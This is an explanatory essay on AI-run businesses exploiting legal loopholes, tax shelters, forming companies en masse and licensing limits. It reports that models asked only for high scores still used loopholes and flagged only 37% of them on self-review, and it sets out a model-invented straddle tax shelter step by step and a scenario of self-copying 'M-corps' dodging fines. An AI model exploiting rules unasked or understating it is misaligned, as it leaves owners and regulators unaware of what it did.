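The simulator is harsher than real government in that its patches are immediate and effortless, whereas a legislature may need a year to agree on an amendment. But legislators can also write broader rules than the model did, and courts can apply anti-avoidance rules to judge a scheme by the law's purpose rather than its wording.

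When the researchers multiplied the point deductions for bad outcomes by up to twenty, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the loopholes. Real penalties may do more to stop a firm from using a loophole than to stop its software from finding one.

The model's refusals and self-review were weak safeguards. The model often refused when Liu and colleagues asked it directly to hack the system and find a loophole. When they asked for the highest score, it almost never refused, but its plans still used loopholes. When asked to review its own plans, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. An owner who tells an AI-run firm to maximise profit might therefore rely on a loophole without having asked for one or knowing about it.

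### How far to trust the simulator

Gemini 3 Flash scored the plans, wrote the patches and judged which plans matched which known loopholes. The researchers checked two of these jobs against human judgment. The model agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and patches. The two people who first labelled the pairs agreed on only 83, so the question is hard for people too. Annotators also accepted 89.8% of the simulator's readings of which actions a plan involved, or 85.9% when cases where the simulator recorded no action are excluded.

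A model trained on another model's scores can learn to exploit that model's biases. To test for this, the researchers showed the untrained model pairs of plans and asked it to predict which one the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the model probably wasn't just exploiting the simulator's biases.

These checks make it likely that SocioHack measures what it is meant to measure, but they don't show that any plan would survive a court case or make money. The annotators judged whether a plan and a patch concerned the same loophole, not whether the plan was lawful. The historical settings are also compact summaries of rules, which are far easier to search than a full municipal code. Liu and colleagues describe the output as hypotheses for experts to verify.

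### Inventing tax shelters

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, had a tax-law expert grade the loopholes. Their dataset, Shelter Check, contains 36 strategies that American taxpayers have used to reduce their taxes, most of them from a public Internal Revenue Service (IRS) register of suspect transactions. The public descriptions are deliberately vague, so experts had to reconstruct each strategy step by step. This took at least nine hours per strategy, and many people in their profession charge over $1,000 an hour.

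In the hardest test, a model received the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and had to devise a strategy. The expert gave full marks only if the strategy worked legally, met the goal and made commercial sense, but it didn't have to match the known strategy. OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks on 11 of the 36 tasks, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7. Both models date from 2024.

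One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund and a straddle. A common trust fund pools several investors' money and passes gains and losses through to them. A straddle is a pair of bets in which one side gains whatever the other loses. In an invented example, the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one side of the straddle is down $100 while the other is up $100. The strategy then has these steps:

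1. The fund closes the losing side, and $90 of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
2. The other investors put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share to 10%.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning side, and only $10 of the gain goes to the taxpayer.

The taxpayer can report a net loss of $80, although the straddle as a whole has lost nothing. Because both sides close in the same tax year, the strategy avoids the restrictions that Congress placed on straddles. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources for a precedent and found none. The model's training data might have included a private planning document, but they think this unlikely because tax advisers guard such documents closely.

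There is also some evidence that the other successes didn't come from memory alone. The public sources for the 36 strategies were almost certainly in the models' training data, yet the models failed on most of the tasks. In an easier test, newer models had to fill in one missing step of a known strategy, and even the best was right only slightly more than half the time. A model that had memorised the strategies would have done better on both tests.

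The models had a lot of help, though, because the experts had picked out the relevant laws for each strategy and cut them down to the necessary passages. In real tax planning, much of the work is realising that a rule about trust funds and a rule about straddles are related. A firm's software would have to find the relevant passages itself in a tax code of millions of words.

### Viable and correct

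Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked the models to judge strategies by two standards. A strategy is correct if the law produces the result the taxpayer wants. It is viable if a reasonable argument supports it, even if that argument may be wrong. Viability corresponds to the "reasonable basis" standard in American tax law, which can protect a taxpayer from penalties if they openly disclose the strategy. Many strategies are viable but not correct. People who use them hope not to be audited, and would probably lose in court if they were.

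An AI-run firm may need only a viable legal argument. If it expects to change the law before a court decides, the argument only has to let it open, keep the fines small and last a few months or years. Uber relied on arguments of this kind in many cities. Relying on a merely viable argument is much riskier where the law punishes honest mistakes severely, or where one ruling can settle the question for a whole state.

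The models were poor at telling a viable strategy from a hopeless one. For each strategy in the dataset, the researchers wrote a broken version by replacing one step so that the strategy clearly failed. The table shows how many real and broken strategies each model accepted when it could not see the experts' legal analysis.

| Model | Real, accepted as viable | Broken, accepted as viable | Real, accepted as correct |
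|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Claude 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude 4 called more than half of the broken strategies viable, when it should have rejected them all. The models often invented facts that would have let a broken strategy succeed, until the researchers rewrote the broken steps to rule those facts out. The last column has no obvious right answer, because a model that declines to call a real tax shelter correct may be right about the law.

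On the stricter question, the three newer models accepted none of the broken strategies as correct. This is weak evidence of their skill, because the researchers had kept revising the broken steps until all three models rejected them. Llama, which was not part of that process, called 11 of the broken strategies correct.

This weakness would limit a firm that wanted to invent loopholes in bulk. If it generated 360 strategies at o1-preview's success rate, 110 would work and 250 would not. At the acceptance rates in the table, filtering them with o3 would keep about 107 of the working strategies and 83 of the failures, so 56% of those kept would work. With Claude 4, the share would be about 43%. The true shares might well be lower, because the experts had made the broken strategies' faults plain and a firm's own failures would often be subtler. When the models graded other models' strategies,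 their grades had a rank correlation of only 0.30 to 0.48 with the expert's, where 1 would mean the same order.

Newer models may be better at checking whether a legal strategy works, and improvement there would help a firm most. A firm can generate strategies for almost nothing, but if only an expensive lawyer can check them, the lawyer's time limits how quickly the firm can find ones that work.

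### Flaws planted in statutes

A third experiment looked for flaws with much larger consequences. In computer security, a zero-day is a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) applies the term to law and sets five criteria. The flaw must be a new discovery about how one law works or how several interact. It must take effect immediately, without a lawsuit or an official's decision. It must come to light outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute doesn't count. It must seriously disrupt government or some other part of society. It must take weeks or months to fix.

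The main example is from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 it emerged that this rule, combined with other countries' citizenship laws, disqualified sitting members. The discovery forced out the deputy prime minister, threatened the government's majority and disrupted its work for about 18 months.

A firm looking for a business opportunity would want a loophole that takes effect immediately and takes a long time to repair, but one that paralyses a parliament would attract far too much attention. Finding either kind takes much the same skill, because both searches involve following definitions and exceptions through several laws to an unexpected result.

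To test that skill, volunteer lawyers altered real legislation with small changes that looked harmless but disabled something important. In one puzzle, slightly narrower definitions meant the act no longer covered conduct that people would expect to be illegal. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to write. The model received shortened versions of the original and altered laws, and had to find the serious flaw and explain its consequences. Another model compared the explanation with the lawyer's.

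The best model, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 10.00%, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.67%, and the other four models scored between 1.85% and 5.19%. With margins that wide, the ranking means little, and the best model's true score could be close to zero or above 20%. All six models date from April and May 2025, so the scores are a historical baseline rather than an estimate of what models can do in late 2026.

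Shortening the laws made the flaws easier to find, which raised the scores. But only the planted flaw counted, so a model that found a different, genuine problem got no credit, which lowered them.

The difference between 10% here and 61% in SocioHack is probably due more to the tasks than to the models. In SocioHack, the model had about a page of rules, several loopholes to find and sixty attempts. The legal puzzles required finding one particular flaw in a much longer text. A firm searching thousands of local codes would also face long texts, but any usable loophole would be enough, and the firm could make as many attempts as it could afford.

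### Searching a formal model of the law

Another way to avoid the models' weak judgment is to translate the law into computer code and search that instead. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) does this for parts of the company and tax law that applies to a multinational business. The program could create subsidiaries in several countries and license or transfer a patent between them, and after each sequence of steps it calculated the profit left after tax. Every complete plan earned the same revenue before tax, so under a neutral tax system all of them should have kept roughly the same amount, but some kept far more. By comparing the most profitable plans, the researchers recovered the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a real scheme in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent through a Dutch one. Every step has to satisfy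 the coded rules, so the search can't produce a plan that breaks them, as a language model can. But it finds only loopholes within those rules, which the researchers had chosen with this scheme in mind. They also had to write most of the code by hand. Even the larger language models they tested translated legal rules too unreliably, which they call the main obstacle to wider use. Coding the laws of thousands of towns by hand would cost more than most local loopholes are worth.

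### Why companies leave loopholes unused

Finding a loophole is only useful to a firm that is able and willing to use it. In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Elizabeth Pollman asks why companies don't use gaps between regulations more often, given how much they can gain. Competition doesn't seem to eliminate the gains. When traders exploit a price difference between two markets, their trades close it, but Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that a difference in regulatory cost can persist because using it doesn't change the rule that created it. Many firms can therefore save money by using the same gap, at least until a government responds.

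Pollman considers *Regulatory Arbitrage*, by the legal scholar Victor Fleischer, the most notable earlier work. In its abstract (TaxProf Blog, 2010), Fleischer identifies five kinds of constraint on restructuring a deal to reduce regulatory costs: legal, business, professional, ethical and political. Pollman describes the business constraint as transaction costs, the expense of arranging a deal.

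None of the five constraints is simply ignorance of the loophole, although transaction costs include the cost of searching for one. If these constraints explain most unused loopholes, better search alone won't change much. AI's effect would depend more on which constraints it weakens.

AI would most clearly lower transaction costs, especially for small gaps. In an example with invented numbers, a gap would save a business $3,000 a year in one town. If a lawyer needs ten hours at $1,000 an hour to find and check it, no business in that town will bother. If software can do the same work for $50, the gap is worth using, and a firm that found similar gaps in 2,000 towns would save $6 million a year. Software lowers only the cost of the thinking and the paperwork. If a plan requires the firm to rent premises, move assets or bring in outside investors, the firm still has to pay for those.

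Professional constraints would probably weaken too. A lawyer who approves a reckless scheme risks their reputation and perhaps their licence to practise, so clients who want aggressive advice sometimes can't get it from a respectable lawyer. Software has no licence to lose, but an investor or business partner may insist on a human lawyer's opinion before going ahead, and the lawyer who signs it takes the same risks as before.

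Some managers refuse to use a loophole because they think it is wrong. Whether software refuses depends on how people build and instruct it. In SocioHack, language models also refused, but mainly when the request sounded bad, and a firm can easily ask for higher profits instead.

AI weakens the legal constraint much less. A court can still decide that a scheme defeats the purpose of a statute, even if software found a reading of the wording that allows it. Partnoy objects to calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal" at all. Better software might help a firm predict which schemes a court would reject, but the results on broken tax strategies suggest that models from 2025 were too likely to approve them.

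*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) adds another limit, which is that laws and resources come in bundles. A company can't take one lenient rule from a place without accepting its other laws, and that place may lack the workers or customers the company needs. A firm that can read every legal code with little effort could compare whole bundles instead of single rules, which would help it choose where to open but wouldn't improve any of the bundles.

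The other is social licence, the public's willingness to tolerate a business whatever the law says. It is close to Fleischer's political constraint, and simultaneous launch could tighten both, because a firm that uses a loophole in 2,000 towns in the same week becomes a national news story, while a firm that uses it in one town may annoy a few residents and a busy council.

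## Companies run by software, and forming many at once

Once an AI-run firm has chosen which legal gaps to use, it needs a legal entity that can hire, sign contracts and hold money. An ordinary company is enough, and software can prepare most of the paperwork to form one, though a person still has to sign a few of the forms. Legal scholars have mostly argued about a more extreme case, a company that no person owns or controls, and officials in Delaware and Argentina have drafted laws for something close to it.

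### Where the forms ask for a person

The usual American choice for a small business is a limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, called members, normally lose only what they put in if the company fails. To form one in Delaware, somebody pays a fee and files a short certificate with the company's name and its registered agent, a person or business in the state that accepts legal papers for it. The certificate need not name the owners. Corporations, the form most large companies take, have stricter rules, and in Delaware every director of a corporation must be a human being.

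Registering for tax is harder to do without a person. A company needs an identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to hire staff, and the application must name an individual who controls the company, called the "responsible party". The IRS issues only one number per responsible party per day. One person would need almost three years to get numbers for a thousand companies, but a hundred people could do it in ten days. Banks also run their own identity checks.

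A company that does business in another state usually has to register there too, with another form, another fee and another registered agent. Selling online to a state's residents often doesn't trigger this requirement. A company that fails to register when required typically owes back fees and fines, and can't sue in that state's courts until it registers. Cities may require a business licence, but not a separate company. As far as company law is concerned, one company with about fifty registrations can therefore trade in every American town and county.

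A simultaneous launch within the United States needs very few companies. The main reason to form more is to limit how much someone who wins a lawsuit against one company can collect, by keeping only a little money in each.

Other countries require more. A British company must have at least one human director, and since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity with the companies registry. The standard German private company needs a human managing director, a notary and €25,000 in share capital. An online business can often sell abroad without a local company, but a firm that needs one in each of thirty countries will have to find people to serve as directors in many of them.

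These requirements reflect a general principle described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners, but responsibility for its conduct ultimately leads back to identifiable humans. No legal system has made an AI system a legal person. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, and a Canadian tribunal refused to treat the chatbot as separate from the airline.

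### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that existing LLC law allows software to control a company through a three-step method.

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the contract that sets an LLC's internal rules, which commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
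3. The person transfers any necessary assets to the company and resigns as a member.

The company then has no members, but its operating agreement remains in force. The program has no legal rights, but it directs a company that can own property, sign contracts and sue.

The resignation is the weak point because, under the model statute that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Critics doubt that a court would let a private contract keep an ownerless company in existence indefinitely under a statute that wasn't written with software in mind. Bayern also has a variant in which two LLCs own each other, so each still has a member after the person leaves. No court appears to have ruled on either version.

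Current law may let an AI run a company even if an AI can't start one. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) cites a 2023 argument that the law of several states doesn't clearly bar AI-operated companies. John Nay, who co-wrote the 2023 article, runs an AI company, Norm Ai. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, whose office registers the state's companies. According to Government Technology, the Secretary of State thought that an AI probably could not start an LLC, because state rules require "human touches". Both statements can be true, because in Bayern's method a person starts the company and hands it over afterwards.

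Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted that Bayern's method works and asked what would follow. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and other antisocial business, where having nobody to punish is most valuable. He thought governments would struggle to stop them for four reasons:

- Software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries.
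- A company can move its legal home quickly.
- Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register.
- Governments compete for registrations, so a strict one loses business to a lenient one.

The third reason became stronger in the United States in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country from a recent requirement to report their owners.

A few places already have laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which their members govern through software on a blockchain. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands both let DAOs register as companies, but *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that registration and some human input are still necessary. Most DAOs also run on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out fixed instructions. ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, describes these contracts as very passive. DAOs are therefore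 a precedent for companies with little human control, but not for companies managed by an AI system.

An owner who wants to profit from an AI-run firm has little reason to use Bayern's method, because it removes the owner, and a company with a member can use the same software for the same work. Rhee argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that giving AI the legal status of a manager is desirable only if it creates more value than using AI as a tool. The method would appeal mainly to somebody who wants the business to continue with nobody to sue or prosecute.

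### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). According to Spotlight Delaware, billionaire Mark Cuban posted on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the state's plans for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which participants can be exempt from some rules.

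The draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent manages "without routine human supervision or intervention". An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and could sue and be sued. It would have exactly one member and would dissolve if it ever had none, which rules out Bayern's method. The general rules for AICs would allow the member to be an individual, but the sandbox would admit only organisations formed in Delaware, so in practice every member would be a company, partnership or trust.

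An applicant to the sandbox has to describe its business and the risks, list each Delaware rule from which it wants an exemption, prove that it has enough capital, and swear that it can shut the AI agent down. The committee that decides, which includes the attorney general and the chief justice of the state supreme court, normally has thirty days and can take another thirty. It can't grant an exemption if the agency that enforces the rule objects. The sandbox would last thirty months, and each participant would have to finish its test within twenty-four.

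Two details make the AIC poorly suited to a business like ride-hailing. First, the exemptions cover only Delaware's own rules, so an AIC would still need whatever licences other states require. Second, participants may test their business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, a term that excludes individuals. Read literally, this means an AIC in the sandbox could sell to other companies but not to the public. It would therefore have no large group of loyal customers to write to officials on its behalf, as Uber's customers did for Uber.

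The application would also require a firm to explain how the law would regulate its business outside the sandbox. A firm that relies on a legal gap would therefore have to describe the gap to officials, or leave it out and risk expulsion. Officials would mostly have to keep the information secret. Applications and reports would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and the committee's decisions would be exempt from ordinary judicial review. Officials could share records with federal agencies and foreign regulators, but the list of permitted recipients does not include regulators in other American states. The committee could make cooperation agreements with those regulators. Without such an agreement, a state where an AIC planned to open next might learn little from Delaware's experience until the final report, which is due up to six months after the last test ends.

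### Who would pay for an AIC's mistakes

The member would not normally be liable for what the AIC does, provided the company was adequately capitalised at the time. Adequate capitalisation means, among other things, that the company's assets exceed its debts by a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State would set. The member would lose this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or by letting it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer quoted by Spotlight Delaware, compares this arrangement to that of any limited liability company. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the protection too generous and its justification underdeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

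The member may have less protection from the company's debts than either of them suggests. The member must add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. A large damages award could push the company's debts above its assets, and the member would then have to make up the difference. Another clause frees the member from the company's debts, so a court would have to reconcile the two. Because it is hard to prove what a machine intended, the draft also presumes that an AI agent meant to do what it did, and meant the consequences that a prudent person would have foreseen.

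An individual would have to represent the member and accept the authority of Delaware's courts. Officials would then have a person to contact, but the draft doesn't make that person responsible for the AIC's conduct.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's part in the proposal. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. TechSpot also reports that Patibanda-Sanchez has cited the fees AICs could bring in. Company taxes and fees already supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, which fits LoPucki's point about competition for registrations.

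Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature as of 19 November, and TechSpot expects it to be introduced in 2027. The subcommittee that has worked on the proposal belongs to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), so its support is not a vote by legislators. The bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. No AIC can exist before 2027, and the bill may never pass.

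### Argentina's non-human corporation

President Javier Milei submitted a broader proposal to Argentina's Senate in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). It would create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots operate. The corporation could sign contracts and hold assets, and would not need human shareholders.

*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the plan's most autonomous version, which resembles a DAO, would need humans. A human legal representative must carry out any act that requires a person's signature. A human promoter, who sets the company up, has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. That is harsher than anything the member of an AIC would normally face, although "at formation" may mean that the promoter is not liable for debts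 the company runs up later.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has objected that with an AI chief executive "it is unclear what kind of sanctions could keep it in check". The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) reports his fear that such an executive would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for it amounts to death. Giving a promoter unlimited liability partly answers his objection, because the promoter would have a strong reason to set the company up carefully. But a promoter can be ruined only once, so someone who promoted five hundred companies would have little extra reason to be careful with the last of them. In early December the Argentine plan was still only a proposal.

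Delaware's sponsors argue in Fortune (2026) for acting first, warning that if the United States offers no accountable form of AI company, the activity will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A legal form that demands capital, disclosure and an off switch will attract firms that want to look respectable. It offers much less to firms that want to avoid accountability, which can use an ordinary LLC or a Marshall Islands company whatever Delaware decides.

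### Companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, made the most detailed case against such companies in a paper from December 2026. They call these companies machine corporations, or M-corps. According to the summary of their argument in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), an M-corp would have the rights of a company but nobody in it who could go to prison, so the worst penalty it could face is a fine or dissolution. Even dissolution might have little effect, because software can copy itself.

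In their scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one, the group files many court challenges at once, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker on a computer network pretends to be many users.

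An invented example shows the incentive to break rules. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $100,000 before anyone acts, and there is a 30% chance of a $200,000 fine. The expected fine is $60,000, so breaking the rule pays. A human manager might still refuse because of the risk of prison. If the company has moved its profits to sister companies and has only $10,000 left when the fine arrives, the government can collect at most $10,000 from it, and the expected cost falls to $3,000.

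Most of that saving comes from emptying the company, which people have long done without AI. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) describes how a trust in Liechtenstein can own a company in Jersey that controls others in the Cayman Islands, which hold a yacht and an apartment for one oligarch. Such structures need lawyers and accountants, so they mostly serve the rich. If software can build and run them for a few hundred dollars in fees, a business with modest profits could afford one too. The same change in transaction costs makes small loopholes worth using.

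Each part of the scenario also faces obstacles that copying software doesn't remove. A program can copy itself in seconds, but a new company starts without a tax number, a bank account, customers or licences. Courts can reverse transfers that a debtor makes to keep money from creditors, though someone must trace the money first. Digital currency is easy to move and hard to recover, but a firm can't move a shop lease or a deposit held by a landlord.

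The flood of lawsuits looks like the weakest part, at least in the United States. Companies there generally need a licensed lawyer to represent them in court, and that lawyer signs the filings and risks penalties if they are frivolous. A thousand lawsuits would require lawyers willing to sign all of them, and judges can combine related cases. AI could draft the documents very cheaply, so one lawyer might handle far more cases, but that lawyer would be an obvious person to hold responsible.

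The Delaware draft would prevent some of this. Each new line of business needs its own application, only the human-run or company member can sue in the AIC's name, and an AIC can't be the member of another AIC. But an ordinary LLC can be a member, and nothing in the draft stops an AIC from owning an LLC. An AIC could apparently own an LLC that is the member of a second AIC, and so on down a chain. The committee could refuse to admit the second AIC, but the rule's wording would not rule out the arrangement.

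*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) presents AI-run corporations as less worrying because governments create companies and can dissolve them, so an off switch already exists. This works well for a single company, but dissolving thousands is slow unless a court can treat them as one business. Another limit is that a government can dissolve only companies formed under its own law. California could ban a Marshall Islands company from operating there, but the company would continue to exist.

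### An accountable human for every company

Hoel and Aguirre's main proposal is that jurisdictions require an accountable human for every company formed or doing business there. That person would need real control over the company as well as responsibility for its conduct. They also want a national registry that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor, much as a licence plate ties a car to its owner. Other proposals include a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read, more liability for developers who build opaque agents, and international money-laundering standards that would cut M-corps off from banks. The ban on unreadable reasoning would help prosecutors, who often have to show what a company's employees intended. Evidence of an M-corp's intentions might be spread across millions of pages of logs.

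At least four American states have banned AI personhood, but these bans would not help, because an M-corp is legally an ordinary company. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, is more useful. When someone sues over harm involving AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI can't use the defense that it acted on its own. But the law only helps if such a defendant exists and can be found.

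The researchers acknowledge two open questions. The first is how far a jurisdiction can restrict companies formed elsewhere. American courts usually leave a company's internal organisation to the law of the state that formed it, so a firm formed outside California could argue that California can't regulate who controls it. California could answer that it is regulating business on its own territory. The second is how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Company services already sell nominee directors, who lend their names to businesses that others control. An AI-run firm could pay a stranger $200 a month to be responsible for a company the stranger doesn't understand. "Real control" is meant to exclude such people, but an inspector would need to look closely at each company to identify them. A cap on how many companies one person may answer for would be easier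 to check.

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, come close to the opposite conclusion. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), Salib argues that giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue would reduce the risk that they attack humanity. In his view, an AI system without rights gains nothing from staying peaceful, because people can take whatever it has or switch it off. A system that can own things and enforce its contracts would gain from long-term trade with people, and would lose those gains if it attacked them.

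The two sides are partly discussing different things. Salib and Goldstein are concerned with capable AI systems that have goals of their own, whereas a firm like Uber with software in place of managers would pursue its owners' profits. They disagree directly on whether property makes an AI system easier to discipline. Salib and Goldstein's reasoning requires that an AI system can actually lose its property. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, it might avoid the loss by moving its property to a copy before the court rules. If the law could treat all the copies as one owner, property might restrain an M-corp much as it restrains a person, but otherwise the right to own property would mostly give the group more places to hide its assets.

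The price of forming companies matters more to the argument about simultaneous launches than the legal novelty of companies run by software, because a firm with a willing owner can already form a company and register it in fifty states. Forming many small companies would also let the firm split up its business, so that each city's fine or lawsuit reaches only one of them. That would protect the firm's money, but a customer in the next town may not trust a company that is a week old and worth $10,000.

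### What AI-run businesses have done so far

Nobody has yet reported an AI-run firm that opened in many jurisdictions at once. The public trials involve a few small businesses in which people approve decisions or do the physical work.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran some of the first trials of businesses run by AI with the startup Andon Labs. In spring 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers and set prices, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded the model to give discounts and because it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, and the business expanded to New York and London.

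The agents still made legal mistakes. They were ready to buy a large quantity of onions at a fixed price for later delivery, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 federal statute bans trading in onion futures. They also offered somebody a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A legal research tool could have caught both mistakes, but the agents didn't check. A firm that surveys thousands of legal codes before it launches can still break a basic rule in its daily business if nothing prompts its software to check.

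Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026. Its AI manager, Luna, decides on stock, prices and daily operations, and writes monthly updates for the shop's blog, according to Quinn. Luna also hires human staff.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that the startup Skyfall AI bought three small digital businesses and runs them with Steve-001, a network of AI agents. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. By Skyfall's own figures, one business has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, and another earns about 3% less than when Skyfall bought it. The third is too new to judge. With so few businesses and no similar human-run ones to compare them with, it is hard to tell how much of either result is due to the software.

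In a simulated theme park business that the company published in late 2025, human players did several times better than the leading AI agents, which is a reason for caution. But models have improved a great deal since then, and a small online business may be easier to run than a theme park.

Human approval could become a serious burden for a firm that runs many businesses. If a business in one town needs ten minutes of a person's attention a day, a thousand such businesses need about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour days. That is far fewer people than a conventional company would employ across a thousand towns, but it is more work than one owner can do alone. A firm that offers the same service everywhere could approve many decisions once for all its locations, and would then need fewer people.

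Faults would spread in the same way. During a website update at one of Skyfall's businesses, a growth agent assigned a task to an engineering agent, and the two kept passing it back and forth. Neither took on the task, and one lacked the access to make the change. Steve-001 eventually changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes. If a firm ran the same agents in a thousand towns, the same fault could stop work in all of them on the same day, though one repair might also fix them all.

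## Licences and physical presence

Forming a company creates a legal entity, but does not permit it to drive passengers, hold other people's money or prescribe medicine. The law lets anyone enter most trades and forbids only particular conduct. For example, anyone can open an online tutoring business, provided they avoid fraud, false advertising and similar misconduct. The law bars people and companies from other trades unless they hold a licence.

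A loophole helps far less where a trade needs a licence, because the general ban on unlicensed practice covers even methods that no rule mentions. Tutors may use a new way of tutoring if no rule mentions it. A firm with a new way of prescribing drugs still needs an official to grant it a licence, even if its software has found a gap in the statute.

Licensing laws have gaps, mostly in how they define the licensed activity. GAO's *Financial Technology*, a 2018 report by the audit office of the US Congress, says that some mobile wallet providers may fall outside the state and federal definitions of a money business because they pass card data along and never transfer the money themselves. Uber used the same kind of argument when it described itself as a technology company rather than a taxi company. A firm that relies on a definition has to stay outside it, so a wallet provider that starts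 holding customers' balances will probably need a licence from that day.

### Moving money in 49 states

A business transmits money when it takes funds from one person to pass on to another, as Western Union does. According to GAO, every state except Montana required a licence for this in 2017. Operating without the licence in a state that treats this as a crime is also a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison even if the person did not know the state required one. Misreading a definition could therefore send somebody to prison, so the error rates of legal research tools are much harder to accept here than in a trade with small fines.

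The details differ from state to state, but an application usually involves these steps:

1. The company files its business plan, accounts and internal controls through a national online system, and names the people who own and run it.
2. Officials check those people's criminal and credit records.
3. The company buys a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay if the company fails to meet its obligations.
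4. It shows that it has enough net worth of its own, and that it will hold safe assets equal to all the money it owes customers.
5. The state reviews all of this before it grants a licence, and examines the company regularly afterwards.

*The Reality of Money Transmission*, by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), notes that people sometimes call the licensing review the "first exam". CSBS represents the state regulators and wrote the piece to argue against a federal takeover of their work. Later examinations come at least every three years, according to the regulators GAO interviewed, and at least every 14 months for a company with licences in 40 or more states.

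The sums are modest for a small company. Under the states' model law, a transmitter with $10 million in assets needs a net worth of $300,000, and the smallest permitted bond is $100,000. If all 49 states required that bond, the company would need $4.9 million of cover. At a premium of 2%, it would pay an insurer $98,000 a year rather than deposit the full amount. The rule on customers' money is more restrictive for a firm that wants to grow quickly. Uber paid for low fares with investors' money, but a transmitter can't spend its customers' balances on winning more customers. CSBS reports that in mid-2024 American transmitters owed customers $131 billion and held $200 billion in permitted assets.

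GAO's *Is the regulatory environment stifling financial innovation* (2018) cites payment and lending firms as saying that state licences may cost $1 million to $30 million in total. In an older article in Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, an executive said that her company had spent just over $10 million and five years on its first 41 licences, or about $244,000 each. The states have since made the process less repetitive, so a new applicant may need less money and time.

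An AI-run firm could prepare 49 licence applications at once and open in all 49 states on the day the last one approved. The simultaneous launch would not surprise regulators, because each would have known about the firm for months, would have its business plan and its owners' names, and could contact the other 48.

### Common rules and a shared review

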